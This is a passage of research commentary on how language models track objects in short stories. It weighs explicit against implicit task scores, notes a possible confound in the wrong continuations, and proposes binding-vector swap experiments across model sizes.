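The explicit scores probably exaggerate how much tracking itself improves. The 1-billion-parameter base model scored 88.5% on the implicit task and its instruction-trained version 78.0%. So the small model could follow most of the stories, even though it often failed to give the answer in the required form.

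The implicit scores may be too high for a different reason. In some published examples, the wrong continuation has the character take the object from a place the story never mentions. In one story, Dora puts a photo in a bag, and the wrong continuation has her take it from a drawer. A model could reject this just because "drawer" is a new word. Replacing the objects with invented words or with absurd ones such as a volcano changed accuracy by no more than 3 percentage points. This shows that the models do not rely on typical pairings of objects and places, but they may still favor places already mentioned.

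Drożdż and Heilbron found that larger models usually track objects better, but they measured only the models' outputs, so their results don't show whether larger models do this by separating binding vectors more clearly. Testing that would require repeating Feng and Steinhardt's swaps on these stories at every model size.
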